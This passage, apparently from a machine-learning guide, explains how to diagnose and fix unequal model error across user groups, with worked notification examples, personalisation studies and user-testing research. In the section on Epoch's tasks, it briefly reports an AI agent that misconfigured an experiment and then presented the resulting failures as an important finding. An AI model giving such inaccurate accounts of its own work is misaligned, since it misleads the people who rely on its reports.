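All three methods set a higher upper limit for men, which supports the idea that men's incomes are harder to predict from these inputs. But the nearest-neighbour method puts the floor for men at 10% or more and the Bhattacharyya method at 4% or less, so at least one of them is wrong. The estimates are better evidence about which group has the higher floor than about how high either floor is.

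**Intensive care.** The second model predicted which of 25,879 patients would die in hospital, using notes that staff wrote in the first 48 hours of intensive care. Chen and colleagues sorted the notes by topic and found that error among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups:

| Ethnic group | Error for cancer patients | Death rate, all patients in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 12.3% | 10.3% |
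| White | 18.5% | 13.4% |
| Asian | 21.6% | 14.2% |
| Black | 25.4% | 10.9% |
| Other | 30.2% | 18.4% |

The researchers varied the amount of training data and estimated that adding more would not reduce the error for these patients. They recommended collecting more information about each patient, such as laboratory results and a fuller history. Different death rates probably explain some of the gap, because a model can do well in a group where few people die just by predicting survival. They do not explain all of it, since Black and Hispanic patients died about equally often. The figures for the smaller groups are uncertain, because only 832 patients were Hispanic and only some of those had cancer.

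**Book reviews.** The third model predicted a reader's rating of a book from the text of the review. Of 13,244 reviews, 18% were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted floors were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggested a shortage of data. Chen and colleagues checked this by training on 1,939 reviews of books by men and a growing number of reviews of books by women. As the numbers became more equal, the error for women's books fell far below that for men's.

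This is the clearest of the three diagnoses because the researchers tested it by changing the balance of the training data. They did so by leaving out reviews of books by men, not by collecting new reviews of books by women. The error floors are not believable, though. A floor of 0.001 would mean that a model trained on unlimited reviews could predict ratings on a five-point scale almost perfectly, but two readers can write similar reviews and give different ratings.

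Equally noisy inputs can produce unequal errors in two groups, as Khani and Liang showed with exam scores. A gap between the groups' noise floors therefore shows that the inputs are insufficient, but not that anybody measured one group less carefully. Research since 2018 has complicated this part of the approach, because a higher floor in one group previously suggested that the inputs were worse for that group.

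### Two curves that meet at 30%

The support teams' error is 30% with 100 examples. (Each model actually trained on about 90 of them, because the team always held back a tenth.) Many learning curves pass through that point. Two of them are:

| Support examples | Error = 2/√*n* + 0.10 | Error = 0.2/√*n* + 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 32% |
| 50 | 38% | 31% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 400 | 20% | 29% |
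| Unlimited | 10% | 28% |

If the steep curve is right, the team needs 400 examples to reach the required 20% error, but if the flat one is right, no amount of data will be enough. To find out, the team repeatedly retrains the model on all its software examples and smaller random selections of its support examples. Each selection should leave out whole agents rather than some notifications from every agent, because the team wants to know what recruiting more agents would achieve.

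The curves are furthest apart at 25 examples, but even there the test set is too small to separate them reliably. Suppose the team averages enough random selections for all 100 support notifications to serve as test cases. With ten agents and the correlation of 0.2 that the team assumed earlier, a measured error of 50% has a margin of 16 points and one of 32% has a margin of 15, so a measured error of 40% would fit either curve. At 50 examples, the curves are only about 7 points apart, and the test can't distinguish them.

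The 26 extra support agents that the team needs for a firmer test score would also help it tell which curve is right. With about 353 notifications from 36 agents, each model could train on about 318 notifications. The steep curve then predicts an error of 21% and the flat curve 29%, with margins of 7 to 8 points. Most results would favour one of the curves, although an error of 25% would still leave the team unsure.

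### Why the floor is hard to estimate

Small errors in the measurements have a large effect on the estimated floor. If the team measures the error at 25, 50 and 100 examples, and calls the results *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃, the curve that passes through all three has the floor

*δ* = (*e*₁*e*₃ − *e*₂²) / (*e*₁ + *e*₃ − 2*e*₂)

Suppose the team measures 50% at 25 examples and 30% at 100. The table shows the curve's predictions for three possible measurements at 50 examples.

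| Error at 50 examples | Predicted error at 200 | Predicted error at 400 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 26% | 24% | 22% |
| 38% | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| 39% | 23% | 17% | Below zero |

Changing one measurement by one point moves the estimated floor by 8 points or more, and can give an impossible value, but the predictions for 200 examples differ by only 3 points. Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with simulated data whose true floors they knew. They explain that at practical sample sizes the shrinking part of the formula usually dominates, so the data contain little information about the floor. A team can use a fitted curve to decide whether to collect the next hundred or two hundred examples, but it should not report the floor as a fact.

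Smith and colleagues describe an earlier warning that error estimates from few examples vary so much that a curve fitted to them can be badly wrong. They separately forecast bias, variance and total error from the results of ten types of model on a range of datasets, and the forecasts correlated very highly with the values they later observed.

Even a well-measured curve can change shape beyond the last measurement. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected learning curves for 28 types of model on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves got worse with more data, or did not flatten out steadily as the formula assumes, to a statistically significant degree. That is almost twice the share in earlier estimates. Some curves rose to a peak and then fell again, some got worse and never recovered, and some dropped suddenly after improving slowly. The usual formulas fitted these curves less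 well.

The risk depends heavily on the type of model:

| Type of model | Curves with a significant fault |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Gradient boosting (many small trees) | 1.9% |
| Random forest (many independent trees) | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |

The team has little reason to worry about the forecast if the notification model consists of decision trees, but should treat it more cautiously if the model is a neural network. Peaks are a particular danger with few examples. For one classical linear method, theorists have proved that the peak is worst when the number of training examples equals the number of inputs. If the team trained that kind of model on support data alone, with 49 inputs, its measurement at 50 examples would fall almost exactly on the peak. The study counted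 a curve as faulty only when the evidence was strong, so the true rates may be higher. It covers tables of data with modest numbers of examples, and does not show how often the curves of very large models are faulty.

### Checking the labels

If labels are unreliable, they account for part of the floor. For a task with a shared right answer, such as spotting spam, a team can have two people label the same cases and count how often they disagree. For notifications, only the recipient knows which ones matter, so the team can instead ask the same recipients about the same notifications again a few weeks later.

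Suppose a recipient departs from their usual answer to a given notification with probability *e*. Two of their answers to that notification will then differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Averaging over notifications leads to the lower-limit formula used by Snoopy, the tool for estimating noise floors, except that *R* is now the share of answers that change. *R* is also the upper limit on the floor that unreliable labels create. For example, if 8 of 100 answers change, that floor is between about 4% and 8%, so most of an error that levels off at 28% would have to come from missing inputs or an unsuitable model. If 32 answers change, the lower limit is 20%, and even a model with perfect inputs could only just reach the required 80% accuracy.

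People who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are. Others may answer differently because their circumstances have changed, for example because they now know how the ticket ended. The team should ask them to judge each notification as it looked on the day it arrived.

The team can also test the inputs by showing an experienced support agent exactly what the model receives and asking the agent to predict the recipients' labels. If the agent is wrong about 15% of them, the noise floor can't be much above 15%, and the flat curve is probably misleading. If the agent is wrong about 30%, the team learns less, because a model might use patterns that people overlook. The team could then show the agent the full ticket history as well. If the agent's predictions improve a lot, the history contains something the model's inputs lack.

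*DC-Check* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022), a checklist for machine-learning projects, recommends finding individual cases that are hard to learn and checking whether each is mislabelled or needs more inputs. Software can rank cases by difficulty, but the ranking often depends on the model used. The notification team has only 30 support mistakes, so it can read them all.

### Trying a new input on a few cases

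Suppose many of those 30 mistakes involve replies to tickets that belong to somebody else, and the team suspects that the model needs ticket ownership as an input. The team can test this without building a data feed. It can look up the ticket owners by hand for the 100 support notifications, add them to the data, retrain the model and score it again, still splitting by user.

The team should compare the two models case by case, because the margins of error on their overall accuracy can be too wide to show a real improvement. Suppose the new model corrects 16 of the old model's mistakes and makes 4 new ones, raising accuracy from 70% to 82%, with a margin of more than 10 points on each figure. If ownership were useless, each of these 20 changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake, and 16 or more corrections would occur about 0.6% of the time. This assumes that the 20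 notifications are independent. If most of the 16 corrections came from two agents, the evidence would be much weaker, and the team should repeat the trial with other agents.

Liu and colleagues recovered most of a model's lost accuracy by adding one input. The model predicted which people earn more than $50,000, and its accuracy fell 10.3 points when it moved from California to Puerto Rico. They trained one model on each place and looked for the people on whom the two models disagreed most. These were mainly college-educated people in business, finance, law and education, whose work depends on communication. The researchers guessed that language was the missing factor and added a census measure of English proficiency, which reduced the drop to 2.1 points. The same input gave no significant improvement when the model moved from California to South Dakota. So even if a trial with support agents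 succeeds, the notification team will have little evidence that ownership would help another weak group, such as managers.

Some inputs cannot be recovered later. Smith and colleagues warn that if a project fails because its records lack a crucial detail that nobody can reconstruct, all the labelling has to be redone. An old log may show who owned a ticket, but it probably won't show whether the recipient was on duty or already on the phone to the customer. The team should record such details when it collects the labels, even if the current model does not use them.

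## Choosing a remedy

Once the team knows why support scores badly, most of the possible remedies drop out.

| What the team found | What can help | In the notification example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples or people | New people from the weak group | Recruit 26 more support agents |
| Inputs that leave out something important | A new input | Record who owns the ticket |
| Different right answers in different groups | The group as an input, or a model for each group | Record the recipient's team |
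| A model too simple for the task | A more flexible type of model | Replace a weighted sum with decision trees |
| A misleading label | A better label | Ask recipients instead of counting clicks |
| Users who differ one by one | A shared model with a personal adjustment | Learn from each recipient's own responses |
| Nothing that the team can fix in time | Abstaining, or a narrower launch | Leave support's notifications unsorted |

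When groups or individual users need different answers, the team has to choose between three designs. A single shared model learns from everyone's data but has to compromise between those answers. Separate models for each group avoid that compromise, but each has less data to learn from. A shared model with a personal adjustment also learns from everyone's data, but it needs some data from each person it adjusts to.

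### Adding the group to the inputs

Telling the model which team the recipient works in lowered the best possible error on build alerts from 17% to 11%. A simple model may be unable to use that information properly, though. Suppose the model adds up points and predicts "matters" when the total is above zero. Every notification starts with *c* points, a build alert adds *a*, and a recipient in a software team adds *b*. The only other kind of notification is a customer's reply. Software teams need the build alerts and support teams need the replies, so the model is always right only if:

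- *a* + *b* + *c* is above zero (build alert, software team)
- *c* is above zero (reply, support team)
- *b* + *c* is below zero (reply, software team)
- *a* + *c* is below zero (build alert, support team)

Adding the two conditions for notifications that matter shows that *a* + *b* + 2*c* must be positive, but adding the two for notifications that don't matter shows that it must be negative. No choice of points can satisfy all four conditions, so the model gets at least one of the four cases wrong, however much data it has. The remedy is to add an input for the combination "build alert sent to a software team", or to use a type of model that can find such combinations itself.

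*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) uses patterns of this kind to prove that the best single model, even when it is given the group as an input, can have an error rate at least 25 percentage points higher than the best pair of separate models. The result holds for weighted sums and for decision trees of limited size.

Adding group traits to a simple model can also make it worse for some people. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, and then added sex and age group as inputs.

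| Group | People | Error without traits | Error with traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

On the training data, the overall error fell by one point, but it rose for young men and older women. On held-back data, using the traits raised even the overall error by one point. The model gives a fixed number of points for being a woman and another for being over 60, so it cannot account for older women differing from the sum of the two.

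Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this common way of adding traits on six clinical datasets. It significantly raised the error for at least one group in four of them. Adding an input for every combination of traits, or training separate models, removed the harm in some datasets and caused new harm in others.

### Separate models and borrowed data

Separate models for each group can represent any difference between the groups, but a small group may not have enough data to train its own model. Dwork and colleagues compared the designs on dozens of public datasets, using an arbitrary yes/no column as a stand-in for the group. On some datasets, separate models did clearly worse than a single model that had the group as an input. The separate models improved when each was also trained on the other group's examples, at a reduced weight. In Müller's study of depression, separate models also did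 slightly worse than one model for everybody.

The right weight depends on how much data the group has and how different the groups are. Dwork and colleagues measure the difference by taking any two candidate rules and asking how much better one is than the other in each group. The largest mismatch between those two answers is the difference between the groups. Their formula then limits how far the chosen rule can fall short of the best rule for the small group. For the pilot's 100 support examples and 900 software examples, with 1,000 candidate rules and 95% confidence, it gives:

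| Difference between the groups | Shortfall, support data only | Shortfall, all data weighted equally | Best weight for software data | Shortfall at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 46 points | 24 points | 0.57 | 23 points |
| 30 points | 46 points | 42 points | 0.22 | 38 points |

These are worst-case limits, so the actual shortfalls would probably be much smaller, but the comparison is still useful. With 100 examples, ignoring the software teams is the worst choice in both rows. It becomes the best choice only when support has about 2,100 examples (for a difference of 10 points) or 240 (for 30 points). Nobody knows the difference in advance, so Dwork and colleagues tried a range of weights from 0 to 1 and kept the one that did best on held-back data.

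Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, propose a standard for deciding whether to split at all. Every group should do at least as well with its own model as it would with the pooled model, and at least as well as it would with any other group's model. They also calculate how much data guarantees this. With two groups, 1,000 candidate rules and an advantage of 10 points in the training data, the formula asks for about 46,000 examples per group. Few teams have that many, so they have to test the split instead:

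1. Start with one model for everybody.
2. Try splitting by each trait, and make the split that is least likely to leave a group worse off.
3. Repeat until no more splits are possible, keeping every version along the way.
4. Discard the versions that fail the standard on held-back data.
5. From the remaining versions, choose the one with the lowest error in its worst group.

Ustun and colleagues compared this procedure with training a separate model for each group. A violation in the table is a group that did significantly worse than it would have with the pooled model or another group's model.

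| Prediction | Groups | Violations with a model for every group | Violations with step-by-step splitting | Models after step-by-step splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Sleep apnoea | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Re-arrest | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Violent crime | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The splitting may not explain all of the improvement, because the step-by-step version in the table also used a slower training method that minimises the number of mistakes directly. With ordinary logistic regression, the same splitting led to five violations, as many as training a separate logistic regression for every group.

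### Checking that no group loses

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a check that any team can run after training one extra model without the group traits. The team scores both models on held-back data, one group at a time, and then scores each group again as if its members had reported a different group. If a group does better under a false label, its members have a reason to misreport their group.

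The check was run on a model that predicts which of 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury will die in intensive care. The table shows how many points of error each group gained or lost compared with a model that did not use sex or race.

| Group | Sex and race as inputs | Separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 3.5 better | 33.1 better |
| White women | 2.0 better | 2.0 better |
| Other women | 6.6 better | 9.1 better |
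| Black men | 2.7 worse | 15.6 better |
| White men | 8.1 better | 3.7 better |
| Other men | 1.9 worse | 1.3 better |

None of the three models is best for all six groups, so Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend using whichever one predicts best for each group. The test set had only about 413 patients across the six groups, so the size of the gains is doubtful, and a team that follows this advice should confirm its choice on other patients.

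The check needs many test cases, a problem Hanashiro and colleagues describe. The earlier example required about 400 per group, and the notification team has only 100 from support.

### Starting from the average and adjusting

When users differ one by one, the team can start each new user at the average and move the estimate as evidence arrives. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose the average user acts on 62% of build alerts, and a new user has acted on 8 of the 10 received so far. The raw figure of 80% rests on ten alerts, so the team mixes it with the average:

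estimate = (alerts acted on + *w* × average) / (alerts received + *w*)

The prior weight, *w*, is the number of alerts the average counts for. With a weight of 10, the estimate for a user who has acted on 8 of 10 alerts is (8 + 6.2) / 20 = 71%. Once the user has acted on 80 of 100, the estimate is (80 + 6.2) / 110 = 78%, and the average has little effect.

The weight should depend on how much users differ. Under the usual statistical assumptions, it equals (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the intraclass correlation. A weight of 10 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. With the correlation of 0.2 that the team assumed for its test set, the weight would be 4 and the new user's estimate would be 75%.

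If the 62% is a mixture of software teams at 90% and support teams at 20%, the formula gives a weight of only about 1, because hardly any users are close to the average. Starting new users from their own team's average would work better. With a weight of 10, someone who has acted on 8 of 10 alerts would then get an estimate of 85% in a software team and 50% in a support team.

Partial pooling keeps the model from judging a user on too few alerts. Someone who ignores their first two alerts has a raw rate of zero but an estimate of 52%, so the model keeps showing build alerts. A user who has acted on only one of five has an estimate of 48%, so the model stops showing them. The estimate then can't recover, because the user has no alerts to act on. The team should therefore move such alerts down the list, or keep showing a few of them, instead of hiding them all.

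### Gmail's Priority Inbox

Google used this combination of shared and personal learning in Priority Inbox, a Gmail feature announced in August 2010 that sorts important messages from the rest (Aberdeen, 2010, *Email overload?*). *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater) describes how the system predicted whether the user would act on a message within a set time, for example by opening or replying to it. It used several hundred inputs, such as the share of a sender's messages that the recipient reads.

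Each message got two scores, one from a model shared by all users and one from a personal model, and the system added them:

chance that the message matters = 1 / (1 + e^−(shared score + personal score))

A shared score of 0.49 alone gives a 62% chance. If the user's personal model adds 0.8, the chance rises to 78%. The personal model stores only how the user differs from everybody else, so a new user with an empty personal model gets the shared prediction.

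Each user also had a personal threshold that a message's score had to reach to count as important. Users differed widely in how much mail they wanted marked, and the system could not infer this from what they opened. It moved a user's threshold after several corrections in the same direction.

Aberdeen and colleagues tested the design on 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand. The shared model alone was wrong on 45% of them. Adding personal models cut the error rate to 38%, and adding personal thresholds cut it to 31%. Half of the improvement came from the thresholds, which are a single number per user. The error rates are high because people mostly mark messages that the system has got wrong. On ordinary mail, accuracy was about 80%, judged by what users did.

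About 2,000 Google employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail than non-users who received similar amounts, and 13% less time reading unimportant mail. Aberdeen and colleagues do not describe randomly assigning people to use it, so some of the difference may come from the kind of people who did.

### Speech recognition for people with atypical speech

Dysarthria is a speech disorder in which nervous system damage impairs control of the muscles used for speaking. Speech recognisers learn mostly from typical speech and do badly on dysarthric speech. Researchers measure this with the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words.

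A better shared model solves part of the problem. Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, added 1,158 hours of speech from 1,246 people, most of them with speech disorders, to about 100,000 hours of other training data at Google. The word error rate on disordered speech fell from 28.8% to 17.5%, and the model did no worse on typical speech. Personal models reached 11.3%, although they were smaller and had an error rate of 38.2% before personalisation. Personalising the large model might have done better still.

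The benefit depended on how heavily the researchers weighted the new data:

| Severity of the disorder | Error without the added speech | With the best weight | With 100 times that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10.7% | 7.3% | 15.1% |
| Moderate | 29.5% | 19.6% | 29.8% |
| Severe | 48.1% | 31.3% | 42.6% |

Tobin and colleagues conclude that the shared model may be good enough for many people with mild disorders, while people with severe ones may still need their own.

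A team can also combine the two. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, adapted Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech recogniser, to eight people with dysarthria. The average error was 70.9% without adaptation, 49.3% after training on the other speakers, and 36.5% after training on the speaker's own recordings. Training on the others and then on the speaker also averaged 36.5%, although the best versions reached 32.6%. The clearer advantage of combining them was that the user needed to make fewer recordings for a similar error. With training on the other speakers first, 128 recordings from the user gave an error of 36.4%, while 256 gave 37.0% without it. One of the clearest speakers got slightly worse results after the model trained on the others, much as the young men did in the sleep apnoea example.

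Two reports from 2026 describe personal speech recognisers in daily use. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) follows one German speaker who recorded 92 hours of fairy tales, then used the recogniser through a phone app and sent back corrected transcripts. These gave the researchers a second test set.

| Training recordings | Error on fairy tales read aloud | Error in everyday use |
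|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| All available | 9.7% | 7.8% |

(The everyday-use figure in the last row comes from a model that had not trained on the corrections.) The 1.4 hours of recording looks almost sufficient when the model is tested on the fairy tales, but that model still made more than one error for every three words in everyday use.

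In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, Condado and Lobo (2026) needed less effort. Condado, who has cerebral palsy, trained Whisper on 3 hours and 22 minutes of his own speech, and the error fell from 30.4% to 12.4%. The test was 100 sentences that Lobo wrote and Condado read aloud on a different day. They have not yet run a controlled test on spontaneous speech. Condado now uses a phone app that repeats what he says in a clear synthetic voice after about two seconds, for instance to order coffee. Before training, Whisper already transcribed his speech far more accurately than the German speaker's, which probably explains much of the difference in effort.

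More personalisation doesn't always help. *Patient-Specific Residual-Error Modeling in Personalized Mandarin Dysarthric ASR* (2026) finds that the mistakes a speech recogniser makes after personalisation follow a distinct pattern in seven of eight patients. A program trained to correct each patient's typical mistakes made nearly five times as many exact repairs as one trained on other patients' mistakes, but it also changed so many correct words that the patients gained nothing overall.

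### What personalisation costs

Calibration requires personal data, and the people who need a personal model most may find it hardest to supply. The German speaker could record only at home and needed long breaks. Tobin and colleagues point out that some disorders affect reading, dexterity or stamina, and that a personal model can get worse over time, so calibration may have to be repeated. For sensors, *From Functional Nanomaterials to Trustworthy Wearable Sensing Systems* (Choi, Suvindran and colleagues, 2026) lists dependence on calibration and device placement among the things that degrade results after the laboratory stage. Corrections during normal use spread the effort out, but they come only from people who keep using a product that is still making mistakes.

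**Privacy and law.** Dwork and colleagues warn that some jurisdictions forbid using different methods, or even different weights, for people of different sex or race in decisions such as hiring. Where the law allows such differences, Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that a team should ask for a sensitive trait, such as HIV status, only if it demonstrably improves predictions for the people who disclose it. If the team needs the trait only to measure each group's accuracy, it should tell people that this is the only use. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) explores ways to meet a similar standard without group records. The notification team can avoid many of these problems by using the recipient's department, which the employer already knows, instead of age or sex.

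Personal models raise their own privacy questions because each one records somebody's habits. After training, Google deleted the inputs it had extracted from messages, and the Priority Inbox team looked for faults only in their own accounts. Condado keeps his recordings on his own computer. The German speaker's recogniser runs on a remote server, which is faster but requires sending every recording over the internet.

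Computing power is a small part of the upkeep cost for simple models. Priority Inbox updated 35 users per second on each processor core, so a million users would take one core about eight hours. Testing is harder, because comparing each of 20 groups' models with the pooled model and with the other 19 takes 400 tests, and nobody can inspect a million personal models one by one. The Gmail design helps because the personal models hold only differences from the shared model, so an improvement to the shared model reaches every user at once.

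### Abstaining or launching to fewer people

A model that gives a probability with each prediction can abstain when the probability is close to 50%. For notifications, this means leaving the message where it would have been without the model. Suppose the model is confident about 60 of support's 100 notifications and gets 51 of them right, but only 19 of the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, its accuracy on the rest is 85%, up from 70% on all 100, but support agents have to sort the 40 themselves.

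The 85% comes from 60 notifications and ten people, so its margin of error is about 13 points, and the team can't yet be sure the model meets the required 80%. They should settle on the cut-off first and then score it on new agents.

Abstaining works only if the model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. The model that lacks the recipient's team as an input gives every build alert in the pilot an 83% chance of mattering, so it would abstain on none of them and be wrong about most of those sent to support agents. The developers should therefore report how often the model abstains for each group and how accurate it is on the remaining cases.

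If the model still falls short for support teams, the team can launch it for software teams only, where its accuracy is 92%, plus or minus about 3 points. The product has to be able to check who qualifies, for example by the department on the user's account, so "people who resemble the pilot users" would not work as a criterion. Support teams could get the simple rule that flags messages mentioning them by name, if it passes the same 80% test.

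A narrower launch leaves the weak group without the benefit and without the everyday use that would produce new labels, so the software model would keep improving while the support model did not. To prevent that, the team can keep paying support agents to label notifications after the launch. It can also decide before the launch what result would be enough to include support, such as 80% accuracy on notifications from at least 36 agents.

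## Testing with people who use the model themselves

The notification model works from recorded facts about a message, so its users can't spoil a prediction by wording something badly. A chatbot's input is whatever its user types. The same is true of an agent, a program that carries out tasks such as changing a booking. A stored set of questions and answers leaves out several things that happen when people use such products:

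- People word the same request differently, and the model may answer each version differently.
- They leave out facts the model needs, often because they don't know that those facts matter.
- They misread correct answers or ignore them.
- They bring a history. Some chatbots store details from earlier conversations and use them in later replies.

Suppose the notification team adds an assistant that recipients can ask, "What do I need to deal with before lunch?" The team could write 200 such questions and score the answers offline. But its engineers would probably write complete questions, while a support agent with a customer on the phone might type "anything urgent" without mentioning that they are covering for a colleague.

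### The same prompts from 800 accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, tested how much a user's account changes a model's replies to the same prompts. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each participant logged in to their own account, pasted 13 prompts into separate new chats, and copied the replies into a survey. For comparison, the researchers sent the same prompts many times to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the developer interface, which keeps no memory between questions.

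Nine of the prompts each asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of the offline replies and 35% of the replies to real users. The clothing company Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%, respectively. On all nine prompts, the replies to real users were more varied than the offline replies.

A personalised product is supposed to suggest different things to different people, so varied recommendations aren't errors. The answers to two multiple-choice questions on college medicine are more worrying. On one, real accounts received all four possible answers, including some that never came up offline. However, Wang and colleagues chose questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so this result does not show how often an account changes a factual answer. The chat products may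 also differ from the developer interface in other ways, such as hidden instructions, so personal history may not explain the whole difference.

Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect without real users. They added one of three kinds of simulated background to each prompt:

- **History:** a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chats.
- **Retrieval:** the WildChat conversation most similar to the question.
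- **Profile:** a short invented description, such as a retired person with eight grandchildren.

The history and retrieval versions gave less varied recommendations than real accounts did, and the profile version tended to give more varied ones. Profiles therefore come closest to reproducing the variety seen in real accounts, but a team would first have to adjust them against data from real users.

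The researchers then tested the models on 514 general-knowledge questions with the history and profile versions, using ten simulated users for each. The same model's score varied more between simulated users than between repeats of the ordinary offline test. Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any offline run. The variation was about as large as the 3.7-point gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard, so a ranking based on the offline test might not hold for people with a chat history.

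Wang and colleagues did not repeat this larger test with people because of the cost. They had limited the survey to 13 prompts because pilot participants dropped out of longer ones. Even so, only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the final survey finished it. A team can cover more questions by giving people different ones. If 800 people answered 13 questions each, all 514 questions could get about 20 answers apiece.

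### People asking chatbots for medical advice

Every participant in that study pasted in the same text, so it could not show what happens when people choose their own words. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about somebody who falls ill at home, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could be relevant. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants read up to two scenarios each, chose a course of action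 and named the conditions they had considered. Each group supplied 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group, who didn't use the chatbots, did about as well at choosing a course of action and better at naming relevant conditions. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which works out to at most about 48% of cases. Without a control group, the researchers would have known that people did poorly with the chatbots, but not that they did no better, and sometimes worse, than people without them.

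The saved conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost. The table gives the share of cases in which the model named a relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The average falls about 26 points, from 94.9% to 69%, when a person has to describe the scenario. It falls at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, because many participants left out a correct suggestion they had received.

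Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Wording also affected the chatbot's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain, in very similar terms, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

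Participants also had trouble choosing between suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than random picks from the chatbots' suggestions.

An exam-style test would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

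The study used models from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. A model that asks for missing symptoms could recover much of what was lost in the first step. The second loss might be harder to remove because it depends on what people do with an answer. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better exam scores will lead to better results with users. The participants were healthy people reading about an imaginary illness, and somebody in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse.

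### Models that lead on benchmarks

When a user hands a whole piece of work to an agent, the test is whether the user can accept the result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

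*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which graders checked each piece of work against a list of things Epoch would expect from an employee. The score is the share of those items the work satisfies, and 100% means Epoch could hand the task over. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% each. Both still failed, because a person would have to find and fix the remaining mistakes. In one experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

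That round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra was then tied for first on the benchmark index, ahead of Fable 5.1, but it did no better than Fable 5.1 on the tasks. A small set of tasks from one employer can't rank models for everyone else, but that employer can use it to decide which work to give to a model. Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

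### Simulated users

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so many developers use simulated users instead. They instruct a language model to play a customer with a particular goal, let it talk to the assistant, and often ask it to rate the conversation afterwards. Two studies in 2026 replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a widely used test, with real people to see whether the results agreed. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop, and the test checks whether it made the right changes to a database.

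Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. They counted features of each conversation, such as polite phrases and complaints, and measured how closely a simulator matched people on each one:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller figure) / (sum of the two figures)

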